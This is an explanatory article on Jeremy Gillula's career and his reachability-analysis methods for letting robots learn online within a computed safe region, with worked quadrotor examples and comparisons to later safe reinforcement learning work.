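# Jeremy Gillula: provably safe robot learning and public writing on technology

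## Gillula's career and how a safe region is computed for a robot

Jeremy Gillula is a computer scientist who worked out ways for a robot to learn by trial and error on real hardware without wrecking itself. He later worked on privacy and civil liberties at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights nonprofit.

Gillula earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2006 and a doctorate from Stanford in 2013, according to Carnegie Council's *Jeremy Gillula*. As an undergraduate he spent four years working on the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, according to InfoconDB's *Dr. Jeremy Giliula*, which misspells his name. Stanford Law School adds that he worked on the vehicles' computer vision and on combining data from their sensors. Claire Tomlin was his main doctoral adviser. When he gave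 a seminar on his thesis work at the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, the lab listed his affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley.

In *My Own Devices*, a profile in the Fall 2022 issue of Caltech's alumni magazine, Gelfand writes that Gillula changed direction halfway through his doctorate, when he noticed that he was losing sleep over how companies treated their users' privacy rather than over what happened to his robot. By October 2014 he was a staff technologist at EFF. Common Dreams' *Jeremy Gillula* lists him as senior staff technologist, and InfoconDB's *Jeremy Gillula* lists him as Tech Projects Director, in charge of the team that builds EFF's public software. Gelfand writes that he spent six years at EFF and was a staff privacy engineer at Google in 2022.

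### Why a learning robot needs a safe region

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to act by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to the reward or penalty they produce. A disastrous trial in a simulator only requires a restart, but on a real machine it can destroy the machine. A heavy penalty for crashing does little to prevent this, because an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the penalty first learns of it by crashing.

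Engineers therefore seldom ran reinforcement learning on physical robots. Gillula's 2013 Stanford thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, addresses one cause, which is that bad training data could lead the robot to take a catastrophic action. The danger is greatest in online learning, where the algorithm learns while the robot is running and each update affects the robot's next movement. The thesis proposes wrapping the learning algorithm in a second controller that intervenes to keep the robot safe. For this controller to work, engineers must first use reachability analysis to compute the situations in which the robot is still safe.

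### Control against the worst disturbance

A robot's state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, altitude and vertical speed are two of them. The control is whatever the robot's computer can command, such as thrust. The disturbance is everything that moves the robot and is missing from its model, wind and modelling error included, and the method assumes that it stays within a known bound. With $x$ for the state, $u$ for the control and $d$ for the disturbance, the model is a rule for how fast the state changes:

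$$\dot{x}=f(x,u,d)$$

The designer also chooses a constraint set, which contains the states the robot is allowed to be in, such as all altitudes between a floor and a ceiling. A quadrotor one metre above the floor satisfies this constraint, but if it is falling at ten metres per second, no available thrust can stop it before it hits the floor. The safe set therefore contains only the allowed states from which some control can keep the robot inside the constraint set forever, despite any disturbance within the bound.

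Reachability analysis finds that set by computing the states from which a system can be driven into, or kept out of, a given region whatever the disturbance does. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep the robot out of the forbidden region and the disturbance tries to push it in. Treating a disturbance such as wind as an opponent covers every case at once, because a control that survives the worst permitted disturbance also survives milder ones. Slides presented by a later co-author of Gillula's and hosted by CPS-VO (2017) define the unsafe set as the initial states "for which disturbance can win".

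The game must specify what the disturbance knows about the controller's moves. The usual compromise, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes it, lets the disturbance react to the control applied up to the present moment but not to later inputs. Mathematicians call such a strategy non-anticipative. The analysis would be needlessly pessimistic if the disturbance could foresee the controller's future moves, and it would miss bad cases if the disturbance could not react at all. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) states the condition formally. Whenever two control histories agree up to a given time, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to that time.

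Under that rule, every starting state is either safe or unsafe, because the definitions of the two sets are exact negations of each other. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the safe set for a given time horizon as the states where, for every non-anticipative disturbance strategy, some control signal avoids the forbidden outcome. The unsafe set contains the states where at least one such strategy leads to that outcome under every control signal.

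### The value function and its equation

Knowing that a state is safe is less useful than knowing by how much. Let $h(x)$ be a margin that is zero or more when the robot satisfies its constraint and negative when it does not; with a floor at altitude zero, $h$ can simply be the altitude. The safety value function is then

$$V(x,t)=\min_{\delta}\ \max_{u}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} h\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

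where $\delta$ ranges over the non-anticipative disturbance strategies and $T$ is the end of the period under study. The innermost minimum picks out the worst moment of the whole trajectory. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) describes the same quantity in words as the worst constraint value over the horizon, under the best possible control and the worst-case disturbance. If $V$ is zero or more, the robot can stay within its constraint for the whole period. If it is negative, the disturbance can force a violation. As the period grows longer $V$ can only fall or stay where it is, and when it stops changing the result is the function $V(x)$ for the "forever" in the definition of the safe set.

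Nobody can compute this by trying every control signal against every disturbance strategy. Dynamic programming breaks the problem into short steps. Over a brief interval the value of a state is the smaller of two numbers: the margin right now, and the value of the state the robot will occupy a moment later if the control is the best available and the disturbance the worst. Shrinking the interval to zero turns this statement into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, here in its variational form:

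$$\min\Big\{\,h(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla V)\Big\}=0$$

$$H(x,\nabla V)=\max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction of state change that increases the margin fastest. Its product with $f$ is the rate at which the margin changes as the robot moves, and the Hamiltonian $H$ is that rate when the control is chosen to maximize it and the disturbance to minimize it. The first term in the braces is zero at states where the worst moment is now. At other states the worst moment lies ahead, and the second term is zero because, with optimal control and the worst-case disturbance, the predicted margin stays constant as the robot moves towards that moment.

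To solve the equation, a computer divides the state space into a grid and works backwards in time. It starts with $V(x,T)=h(x)$, because no time remains for the state to change, and at each backward step it updates every grid point from its neighbours. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) uses this method and distinguishes the backward reachable set, which holds the states that lead into the forbidden region at exactly the final time, from the backward reachable tube, which holds those that lead into it at any time up to then. Avoiding collisions requires the tube, because a collision at any time during the period is a failure. The safe set is every state outside the tube.

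The finished function also supplies a controller. *From Space to Time* (2025) obtains the optimal safety control from the gradient of $V$, using the $u$ that maximizes $H$ at each state. According to the same paper, grids work well for low-dimensional systems. But grids grow quickly with dimension. With 100 values per variable, a grid has ten thousand points for two variables and a trillion for six.

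### A falling quadrotor, worked through

A case simple enough to solve by hand shows what the equation produces. Take a quadrotor that moves only up and down, with altitude $y$ above a floor at zero and vertical speed $v$. Suppose its motors can give it a net upward acceleration of at most $a$ after gravity, and that the disturbance can add or remove up to $D$, with $D$ smaller than $a$. When the vehicle is rising or still, the worst moment is now and $V=y$. When it is falling, the best control is full thrust, the worst disturbance is a steady downward push, and the vehicle slows at the rate $a-D$. The elementary formula for stopping distance then gives

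$$V(y,v)=y-\frac{v^2}{2(a-D)}\qquad\text{for } v<0$$

This function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation because two terms in the Hamiltonian cancel. The altitude part of the gradient contributes $v$, and the speed part contributes $-v$ under full thrust and the worst push. The speed part of the gradient is positive, so more upward speed means more margin, which confirms that full thrust is the safe action.

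As an illustration, suppose $a$ is 5 metres per second squared, $D$ is 0.5, and the quadrotor is falling at 3 metres per second. It needs 1.0 metre to stop, compared with 0.9 metres in still air. At an altitude of 1.2 metres, $V$ is 0.2 and the quadrotor is safe. If the true disturbance can reach 2, the stopping distance grows to 1.5 metres, $V$ at the same altitude is −0.3, and the quadrotor can hit the floor.

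The computed safe region is only as accurate as the bound $D$. If an engineer sets $D$ too low, a strong gust can break the safety guarantee. Setting it too high restricts the robot, because as $D$ approaches $a$, the required altitude grows without limit and the safe set shrinks to states in which the robot can do very little.

### The backflip

In *Design of guaranteed safe maneuvers using reachable sets*, Gillula, Huang and colleagues (2010) applied the method to the harder task of making a quadrotor do a backflip on its own. The group, which included Tomlin and Michael Vitus, used one of Stanford's STARMAC vehicles, which are small rotorcraft for control experiments. The controller did no learning. The flip tested whether reachable sets could guide the design of a manoeuvre that passes through states no ordinary flight controller would allow, including upside down with the motors off.

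The design treats the flip as a hybrid system, one that moves continuously within a mode and switches between modes at chosen moments. In the first of its three modes, the impulse mode, the motors set the vehicle rotating. In the drift mode, the vehicle turns over in free fall with its motors off, because thrust while inverted would push it towards the ground. In the recovery mode, the motors restart, stop the rotation and return the vehicle to level flight.

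The flip can fail at the switch between modes even if each mode works on its own. If the vehicle is spinning too fast when the drift ends, the recovery controller can't recover it, however good the controller is. Gillula and colleagues therefore worked backwards. They began with the states they wanted after recovery, roughly level and with little rotation, and computed every state from which the recovery mode reaches that target despite the disturbance. The drift had to end inside this larger set. They then computed the states from which a drift would end there, and these became the target for the impulse. Within the model, a vehicle that switches only when it is inside the next mode's set is guaranteed to complete the flip.

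Unlike in the earlier game, the controller must now reach a target as well as stay out of danger. *From Space to Time* gives a formula for this in which a state has a positive value only if the controller can bring the robot into the target at some moment and keep it within its constraints until then. During the drift, the motors are off and the controller can't act, so the calculation must include only states from which every permitted disturbance leads to an acceptable end.

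Even in a single vertical plane, the quadrotor has six state variables: horizontal position, altitude, tilt angle, and the rate of change of each. A grid over all six was computationally intractable, so the group split the model and analysed rotation separately from vertical motion. The two are still connected, because the rotation determines how long the motors stay off, and therefore how far the vehicle drops. For example, if a drift takes half a second, a vehicle that starts it with no vertical speed falls about 1.2 metres and ends at 4.9 metres per second. With the braking figures from the example above, it would need another 2.7 metres to stop. A split analysis has to account for this connection, or the flip could be unsafe even if the analysis of each part is correct.

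The analysis allowed for disturbances of about 5% of nominal thrust. If nominal thrust means the thrust needed to hover, that is an acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared, enough to cover light wind and small errors in the motors' output.

The 5% allowance was too small to cover the motors' behaviour at switch-off. The model assumed that thrust vanished when the drift began, but the real motors were slow to stop, and the propellers kept producing thrust as they spun down. At the start of the spin-down, this unmodelled thrust can be close to its full previous value, many times the allowance. Widening the bound to include it would have drastically shrunk the safe sets to account for a brief, predictable effect, so the group added another mode to represent it. The repair was sensible, but people discovered the need for it by running the hardware, not through the reachability computation.

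The paper reports three trials in which the quadrotor completed the flip, and others that failed because of software bugs and broken hardware. The three successes show that the manoeuvre is physically possible and that the quadrotor can fly the chain of sets, but they do not give a success rate.

The failures need not contradict the mathematics. The guarantee applies only to a vehicle that obeys the modelled equations, runs the intended control law and meets disturbances within the bound. A broken part changes the equations, and a software bug means the vehicle is running a different control law. Neither is a variable in the game, so no choice of $V$ could have excluded them. A proof of this kind can rule out crashes caused by a manoeuvre that, as designed, cannot succeed from the vehicle's current state, but other causes have to be dealt with through testing and maintenance.

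## Letting a robot learn inside the safe region

After the backflip, Gillula and Tomlin used the same kind of computation to mark out a region in which a learning algorithm can try any action. They called the method Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability (GSOLR).

Earlier groups had run learning algorithms on real vehicles, but they improvised the safeguards. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017), which Gillula co-wrote while at EFF, gives three examples: a trained pilot stood ready to take over an autonomous helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor flew inside a safety net. Each safeguard suited only its own demonstration, and handovers to a pilot are notorious for causing accidents.

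The theoretical proposals had their own drawbacks. Some researchers let the algorithm switch only among controllers they had designed to be safe, which guaranteed safety but left little to learn. Others penalized the risk of reaching a failure state, which let the algorithm learn freely but couldn't guarantee that it would avoid failure. GSOLR was meant to guarantee safety while still letting the algorithm learn freely.

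### The steps and the control law

For a quadrotor learning to control its height, the method runs as follows.

1. The engineer chooses the constraint set, for example all altitudes between 0.5 metres and the ceiling.
2. The engineer sets a bound on the disturbance.
3. A computer solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for the value function $V(x)$, which gives the safe set and the safe action at every state.
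4. The quadrotor starts inside the safe set, and the learning algorithm flies it.
5. If the state reaches the boundary of the safe set, a safety controller imposes the safe action. It hands control back once the state is inside again.

The last two steps make up the least-restrictive control law. Write $\kappa_\ell(x)$ for the action the learning algorithm proposes in state $x$ and $\kappa^*(x)$ for the safe action, the control that does most for the safety margin against the worst disturbance. The robot then carries out

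$$\kappa(x)=\begin{cases}\kappa_\ell(x) & \text{if } V(x)>0\\ \kappa^*(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Intervening at the boundary is enough because a physical state changes continuously. A quadrotor must reach the boundary of the safe region before it can enter an unsafe state, and at the boundary some control can still keep it inside.

The calculation of $V$ does not depend on the learning algorithm. The guarantee is therefore the same for a well-trained controller, an untrained one and one with a programming error, and engineers can replace the algorithm without repeating the safety analysis. This improves on the backflip, where any software bug could end the flight. Under GSOLR, a bug in the learning code reduces performance, although a bug in the safety controller can still cause a crash.

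At the boundary, the safety controller could choose the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal instead of the action with the greatest margin. Fisac and colleagues note that this would in principle be sufficient, but they prefer the action with the greatest margin because it moves the robot further from danger, which helps if the model is slightly wrong.

Real controllers also check the state only at intervals. With twenty checks a second, a quadrotor falling at 2 metres per second drops 0.1 metres between checks and could cross the boundary unnoticed. Engineers can allow for the delay by switching at a positive value of $V$ instead of at zero. This works because the controller can also hold the robot inside any smaller region defined by $V(x)\ge\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is zero or more, as Fisac and colleagues prove.

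### What an over-cautious bound costs

The following figures are an illustration, not data from an experiment. A quadrotor is falling at 2 metres per second towards a lower limit of 0.5 metres, and in still air it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the disturbance can reach 1 metre per second squared, the worst case leaves 4 for braking, and the stopping distance is

$$\frac{2^2}{2\,(5-1)}=0.5\ \text{m}$$

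The safety controller must therefore take over at an altitude of 1 metre. If the engineer sets the bound at 3 instead, only 2 metres per second squared remain for braking, so the stopping distance doubles to 1 metre and the controller must take over at 1.5 metres.

The larger bound also slows every descent the algorithm can try. The permitted speed at a given altitude varies with the square root of the worst-case braking rate, so halving that rate lowers the speed limit by about 29% at every altitude. At 1 metre, the limit falls from 2 metres per second to 1.4.

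If the real disturbance never exceeds 1, the excluded states were safe. The algorithm collects no data there, so the robot can't learn a fast descent close to the limit, even if the task calls for one. Underestimating the disturbance is worse. If the engineer assumes 1 and the real downward push is 3, the safety controller takes over at 1 metre, and the quadrotor is still falling at 1.4 metres per second when it crosses the limit. The bound should be as tight as possible while still covering the disturbances the robot will meet, but there may be little evidence of how large those are before the robot has flown.

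### The pendulum and the ground vehicle

Gillula and Tomlin published an early version of the approach in *Guaranteed Safe Online Learning of a Bounded System* (2011). A bounded system here is one whose exact behaviour is unknown but stays within known limits. The engineer needs those limits to compute a safe set, and the learning algorithm then learns how the system behaves within them.

Gillula's thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, first demonstrates the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep balanced upright. The pendulum is a standard first test because its state has only two variables, angle and rate of rotation, so a computer can easily solve for the safe set on a grid. It also has a clear point of no return, because a weak motor can't produce enough torque to bring the rod back once it leans too far or falls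 too fast.

In the hardware experiment, which Gillula and Tomlin published in 2012, a quadrotor had to keep a moving ground vehicle in its field of view at all times while it built a model of how the vehicle moved. Failure meant losing sight of the vehicle, which shows that the constraint set can describe requirements other than avoiding collisions. The vehicle's driving took the place of wind in the safety game. The vehicle's dynamics were unknown but bounded, and the quadrotor had to be ready for any manoeuvre within the bound.

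In this task, flying higher let the quadrotor see more ground and made it less likely to lose the vehicle, but gave it a less precise view of the vehicle's motion. A controller designed only for safety would stay high and learn slowly, while one designed only to gather information would descend and risk losing the vehicle. Gillula and Tomlin compared GSOLR with both. GSOLR kept the safety-only controller's guarantee while still learning how the vehicle moved.

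The pendulum demonstration shows that the control law works when the simulation matches the model, and the tracking flight shows that it can run fast enough to be useful on a real vehicle. In his seminar at the GRASP Lab, Gillula presented the work as evidence of robustness to errors in the learning algorithm. That does not include robustness to errors in the model of the robot or its target, which the safe set still depends on.

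### Learning the disturbance as well

In the original method, the engineer fixed the disturbance bound before the robot moved. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) replaced the fixed bound with one learned from flight data and called the new version Iterated GSOLR (IGSOLR). A later co-author explained in slides hosted by CPS-VO that they made the change because the first unsafe set was "too restrictive".

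The robot can measure the disturbance in its current state by subtracting the acceleration its model predicts from the acceleration estimated from its sensors. If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared and the quadrotor achieves only 0.1, something unmodelled is accelerating it downward at 0.3. IGSOLR collects these differences during flight and fits a model of the worst disturbance to them. This model can be a formula with a few adjustable numbers or a nonparametric estimate such as a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The computer periodically refits the disturbance model and recomputes the safe set from the new bound while the learning algorithm continues to run.

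The learned bound can differ from state to state, which matters as much as the use of data. A single bound has to cover the worst disturbance everywhere, even though air, for example, behaves differently close to the ground. If the disturbance on the falling quadrotor can reach 3 metres per second squared only in the lowest quarter of a metre above the limit, and 1 everywhere else, the quadrotor needs 0.375 metres to slow from 2 metres per second to 1, and the last 0.25 metres to stop. That is 0.625 metres in total, compared with 1 metre under a uniform bound of 3. The algorithm recovers most of the lost room, and the safety controller still allows for the larger disturbance near the limit.

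Gillula and Tomlin tested IGSOLR on a quadrotor that learned to control its altitude by reinforcement learning on the real vehicle. The learned controller performed better than the one they had tuned by hand, and the vehicle stayed safe. The thesis applies the same extension to the pendulum. The altitude result shows that the safety layer left enough freedom for useful learning, but not how good the learned controller was in absolute terms, because the researchers compared it only with their own hand-tuned design. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, IGSOLR was the first algorithm in the robotics literature to learn worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety.

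Computing time limits how often the robot can update its safe set. Fisac and colleagues say that a recomputation typically takes seconds or minutes, and that some have to run offline. Until the new set is ready, the robot flies using the old one. The computation gets harder as the number of state variables grows. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) reports that methods that learn a safe set and a controller together give strong results for systems with two or three variables but struggle beyond that. It proposes starting each computation from the previous answer instead of from scratch. Altitude control was a favourable case for IGSOLR because it needs only two variables, height and vertical speed.

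The learned bound also makes IGSOLR's safety guarantee depend on an estimate from the states the robot has visited so far, whereas GSOLR's depends on an assumption that the engineer can make as pessimistic as the task allows. The robot most needs the estimate in states it has not yet visited. A quadrotor that has flown only in calm air could infer that disturbances are small, enlarge its safe set and then meet a gust that the new set does not allow for.

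### What the learner gains from being overruled

GSOLR works with any learning algorithm because it keeps safety and learning separate. The main objection to it is that this separation can mislead the learner. When the safety controller overrules the learner, the robot carries out a different action from the one the learner proposed. If the algorithm attributes the outcome to its own proposal, it may learn the wrong lesson. For example, if a quadrotor's learner proposes cutting the motors near the floor, the safety controller applies full thrust instead. The quadrotor survives, and the algorithm may never learn that its proposal was dangerous.

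The learner may then keep driving the robot to the boundary, with the safety controller pushing it back each time. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering." The robot remains safe, but it spends its time at the edge of the region and learns little about the task.

Gillula was among the researchers who raised this problem with his own method. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), which he co-wrote with Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, responds to it by adding a logarithmic penalty near the boundary to the quantity the learner tries to optimize. In its simplest form, such a penalty is $-c\log V(x)$, where $c$ is a positive constant. With $c=1$, it is zero where $V$ is 1, about 2.3 where $V$ is 0.1 and about 4.6 where $V$ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary. The learner is therefore penalized for nearing the boundary before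 the safety controller has to act.

Unlike a penalty for crashing, the logarithmic penalty can be applied while the robot is still in a safe state, because the computer already knows $V$. The safety guarantee does not depend on the penalty, because the least-restrictive law still applies even if the penalty has no effect on the learner's behavior. But the penalty changes the task. If the best safe trajectory runs close to the boundary, the penalty will lead the learner to a worse one, and the engineer has to account for this when choosing $c$.

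Akametalu and colleagues tested their scheme on a real quadrotor in flight and in simulations of a cart-pole, a cart that moves along a track to balance a hinged pole.

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019), Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, who were outside the group, objected that the backup controllers in some approaches, including Gillula and Tomlin's tracking paper, keep the robot safe but do not guide its learning, which makes exploration less efficient. Their alternative, RL-CBF, changes both how the safety controller intervenes and what the learner does afterwards.

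The intervention relies on a control barrier function, a margin $h(x)$ that is zero or more inside the safe region. At each time step the safety controller makes the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.1$, for instance, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step. The robot therefore slows its approach to the boundary progressively, whereas under GSOLR the learner has full control until the boundary and none once the robot gets there.

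RL-CBF then builds the corrections into the next version of the controller. In training round $k$ the robot carries out

$$u_k(x)=u^{\mathrm{RL}}_k(x)+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}c_j(x)+c_k(x)$$

where $u^{\mathrm{RL}}_k$ is the learned part, the sum contains the corrections from earlier rounds, and $c_k$ is the new correction. Suppose a car's learner proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the safety controller subtracts 3, so that the car brakes at 1. An ordinary override would leave the learner to improve on its proposal to accelerate. RL-CBF starts the next round from the braking that the car actually did. As the combined controller comes to propose safe actions by itself, the new corrections shrink towards zero.

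Storing every earlier controller would be impractical, so Cheng and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the sum. The approximation does not affect safety, because the newest correction still checks the final action, but their mathematical guarantee on performance may no longer hold.

They tested the method in two simulations, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. The first task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, although the controller's model overstated both its mass and its length by 40%. With RL-CBF, the pendulum never left the safe region during training, and both algorithms quickly came close to the best solution. Without it, both violated the limit severely as they learned. In the second task, the algorithm drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep a gap of 2 metres. Neither algorithm broke this limit with RL-CBF,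 but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without RL-CBF.

These results support the safety claim better than the criticism of GSOLR. Cheng and colleagues compared RL-CBF with the same algorithms running unprotected, but not with a learner under a separate override like Gillula's, so the faster learning could come from the guidance, the protection or both. RL-CBF also needs a valid safe region to start from, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that computing one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Reachability analysis supplies such a region for small systems, so the two methods could work together.

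A more recent result suggests that an override need not harm the learner. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treats the safety controller, or filter, as part of the environment, so the algorithm can learn what its proposals lead to after correction. Oh proves that, if the filter is permissive enough and stays in place after training, an algorithm that finds the best policy in this environment performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, there were no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners.

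The theorem concerns performance after enough training, so it does not resolve Cheng and colleagues' complaint that a separate safety controller makes learning slow. Slow learning still matters on a real robot, where each trial takes time and wears the hardware. Oh advises training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. For a filter built by reachability analysis, that means using the tightest disturbance bound that still holds on the real machine.

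## Detecting when the safety model is wrong

GSOLR and IGSOLR cannot guarantee safety if the true disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. The least-restrictive control law has no check for this, because it depends only on $V(x)$, which was computed from the same faulty bound.

The robot can measure the disturbance throughout a flight, which gives it evidence about the bound. In their 2014 paper, Akametalu, Fisac, Gillula and colleagues used these measurements to estimate the bound with a Gaussian process, and to shrink the allowed region during the flight when new measurements differed too much from the estimate.

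### Estimating the disturbance

A Gaussian process starts with an assumed average for the unknown function and a rule, called a kernel, for how closely its values at two states are related. A common kernel, which Fisac and colleagues used in their later flights, is the squared exponential. For a single state variable it is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the disturbance and $\ell$ is the distance over which one measurement says much about another state. Suppose the assumed average is zero and the robot measures a disturbance $\hat d$ at state $x_1$, with noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. The estimate at any state $x$ then has mean and variance

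$$\bar d(x)=\frac{k(x,x_1)}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2}\,\hat d,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\sigma_f^2-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

With many measurements, matrices take the place of these fractions. The 2014 method takes the band within two standard deviations of the mean as the disturbance bound at each state:

$$\hat D(x)=[\,\bar d(x)-2\sigma(x),\ \bar d(x)+2\sigma(x)\,]$$

For example, suppose $\sigma_f$ is 1 metre per second squared, $\sigma_n$ is 0.1 and $\ell$ is half a metre, and a quadrotor measures a disturbance of 0.8 at an altitude of 1 metre. The bound at that altitude becomes 0.79 ± 0.20. Half a metre lower it is 0.48 ± 1.59, and at the floor it is 0.11 ± 1.98, almost the same as before the measurement.

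The band therefore stays wide where the robot has not flown, which partly answers the worry that IGSOLR might treat calm air in one place as evidence of calm air everywhere. But the computer also fits $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ to the flight data. A short, uneventful flight can make $\sigma_f$ too small or $\ell$ too large, and the band will then be too narrow in the states where the robot has the least data. The two-standard-deviation band also has about a 95% chance of containing the disturbance at any one state, but a lower chance of containing it at every state at once.

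### The reliability margin

The robot needs a measure of how well the bound is holding up. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, his doctoral dissertation, defines a reliability margin. When the disturbance is a single number and the bound has half-width $w(x)$, the margin reduces to

$$\lambda(x)=1-\frac{|d(x)-\bar d(x)|}{w(x)}$$

The value is 1 when the measured disturbance is at the centre of the band, 0 at the edge, and negative outside it. Once the value is negative, the safety guarantee no longer holds at that state.

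The controller acts before then, when $\lambda$ falls to a threshold the team set at 0.1. It sets a new minimum, $V_L$, equal to the value of $V$ at the robot's current state. The learning algorithm may then act only where $V(x)>V_L$, and the safety controller flies the robot everywhere else. For example, suppose the bound runs from −1 to 1 and the robot measures 0.95 at a state where $V$ is 0.3. The margin is 0.05, so the algorithm may no longer act where $V$ is 0.3 or less. A higher threshold would trigger the change sooner, but it would also restrict the algorithm over small, harmless discrepancies.

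### Why one correct level is enough

Retreating to a smaller region of the same value function works even when there is evidence that the function is wrong, because safety does not require the bound to be right everywhere.

Take all the states where $V$ equals some number $\alpha$, which together form a level set. As with the boundary of the safe set, a robot that starts with $V$ above $\alpha$ must pass through this set before $V$ can become negative. If the true disturbance is within its bound at every state on the set, the safe action can stop the robot there, because

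$$\max_u\min_{d\in\hat D(x)}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \ge\ 0$$

This inequality holds because $V(x)$ has stopped changing as the time horizon grows. If the disturbance could force $V$ down from some state, a longer horizon would give that state a lower value, so the computation would not yet have converged.

For the falling quadrotor, $V$ is never greater than the altitude, so every state with $V=0.5$ has an altitude of at least 0.5 metres. If the bound is correct above that altitude and wrong below it, the ordinary guarantee fails, because it relies on the boundary $V=0$, which includes states close to the floor. But the level $V=0.5$ lies entirely in the region where the bound is correct, so a quadrotor taking the safe action there cannot fall below $V=0.5$.

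The controller doesn't have to identify which level is correct, because it takes the safe action at every state with $V\le V_L$, so the robot cannot pass the first correct level it meets on the way down. The warning must come while the robot still has a correct level at or below its current one, so the threshold is above zero. If the disturbance varies gradually from place to place, the margin shrinks before the bound fails.

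Fisac and colleagues calculate the minimum time the bound will hold by dividing the distance from the measured disturbance to the edge of the band by the fastest rate at which that distance can shrink as the robot moves. If the measurement is 0.4 metres per second squared inside the edge and the distance can shrink by at most 4 metres per second squared each second, the bound will hold for at least 0.1 seconds. But an abrupt gust can eliminate that distance without warning.

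### The 2014 flights

The team flew a quadrotor on 60-second trajectories to compare the new controller with the standard one. Akametalu gives the altitude limits as the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. For the main test, the team deliberately gave the vehicle a prior disturbance bound ten times too small. The quadrotor hit the ground twice under the standard method and did not hit it with the reliability check.

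The comparison shows that the check can protect a real vehicle when the model is badly wrong. But the test was small and the researchers chose the failure in advance, so it does not show how often the check would fail on other kinds of error.

### A general framework

Fisac and colleagues developed these ideas into a broader framework, in a paper posted as a preprint in 2017 and published in a journal online in 2018 and in print in 2019. Gillula is the third of six authors on the 2014 paper and the fifth of six on the later one. The later paper consolidates the 2014 work and Gillula and Tomlin's two 2012 papers. Its learning controller treats climbing and descending flight separately, a design choice borrowed from IGSOLR. Akametalu's dissertation includes thanks to Gillula and others in a "Safe Learning Team" for guidance and mentorship on the 2014 paper.

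Fisac and colleagues set three requirements for any general method of safe learning. It should keep the system safe with high probability, given what is known, work with any learning algorithm without modifying it, and intervene only when safety strictly requires it, returning control as soon as possible. GSOLR already worked with any algorithm and intervened only at the boundary of the safe set, so their main advance concerns the probability of staying safe.

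The reliability margin treats each measurement as exact, although sensors are noisy. The new framework updates the Gaussian process with all the measurements so far and calculates the probability that the old bound still holds. Suppose the safe set is based on a bound of ±1 on the disturbance, which has a 95% chance of holding at some state. New data then shift the estimate there to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that the disturbance lies within ±1 falls to about 75%. If the engineer has set the threshold at 80%, the safety controller takes over.

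This test has two versions. The global version calculates the probability that at least one level set between zero and the robot's current $V$ is correct throughout. If that probability is at least 95% when the safety controller takes over, the robot has at least a 95% chance of staying safe forever. But a level set contains infinitely many states, so the computer must check a sample of them together. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. The local version calculates the probability that the bound holds at the robot's current state. It is fast enough for flight, but it guarantees only that the safe action keeps $V$ from falling at that moment, with at least the calculated probability.

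Both results assume that the robot observes its full state, that the disturbance is a fixed function of that state with a limit on how sharply it can vary, and that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance accurately. The computer refits $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ only when it computes a new safe set, because refitting after every measurement would take too long. Between refits, surprising measurements can therefore shift the Gaussian process's estimate but cannot increase its uncertainty.

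### Three experiments with the framework

In the first experiment, Fisac and colleagues tested the override without the new confidence check. They started a quadrotor in mid-air with every setting of its learning controller at zero, so it fell at first. The safety controller, using a bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared, applied full thrust and stopped the vehicle just above the ground. The quadrotor then chattered near the boundary of the safe set and learned little. At about 40 seconds the learning controller made it climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target, which alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres above the floor. The flight supports the claim that the override protects the quadrotor even when the learning controller is useless, but also shows the slow learning that critics of a separate override complain about.

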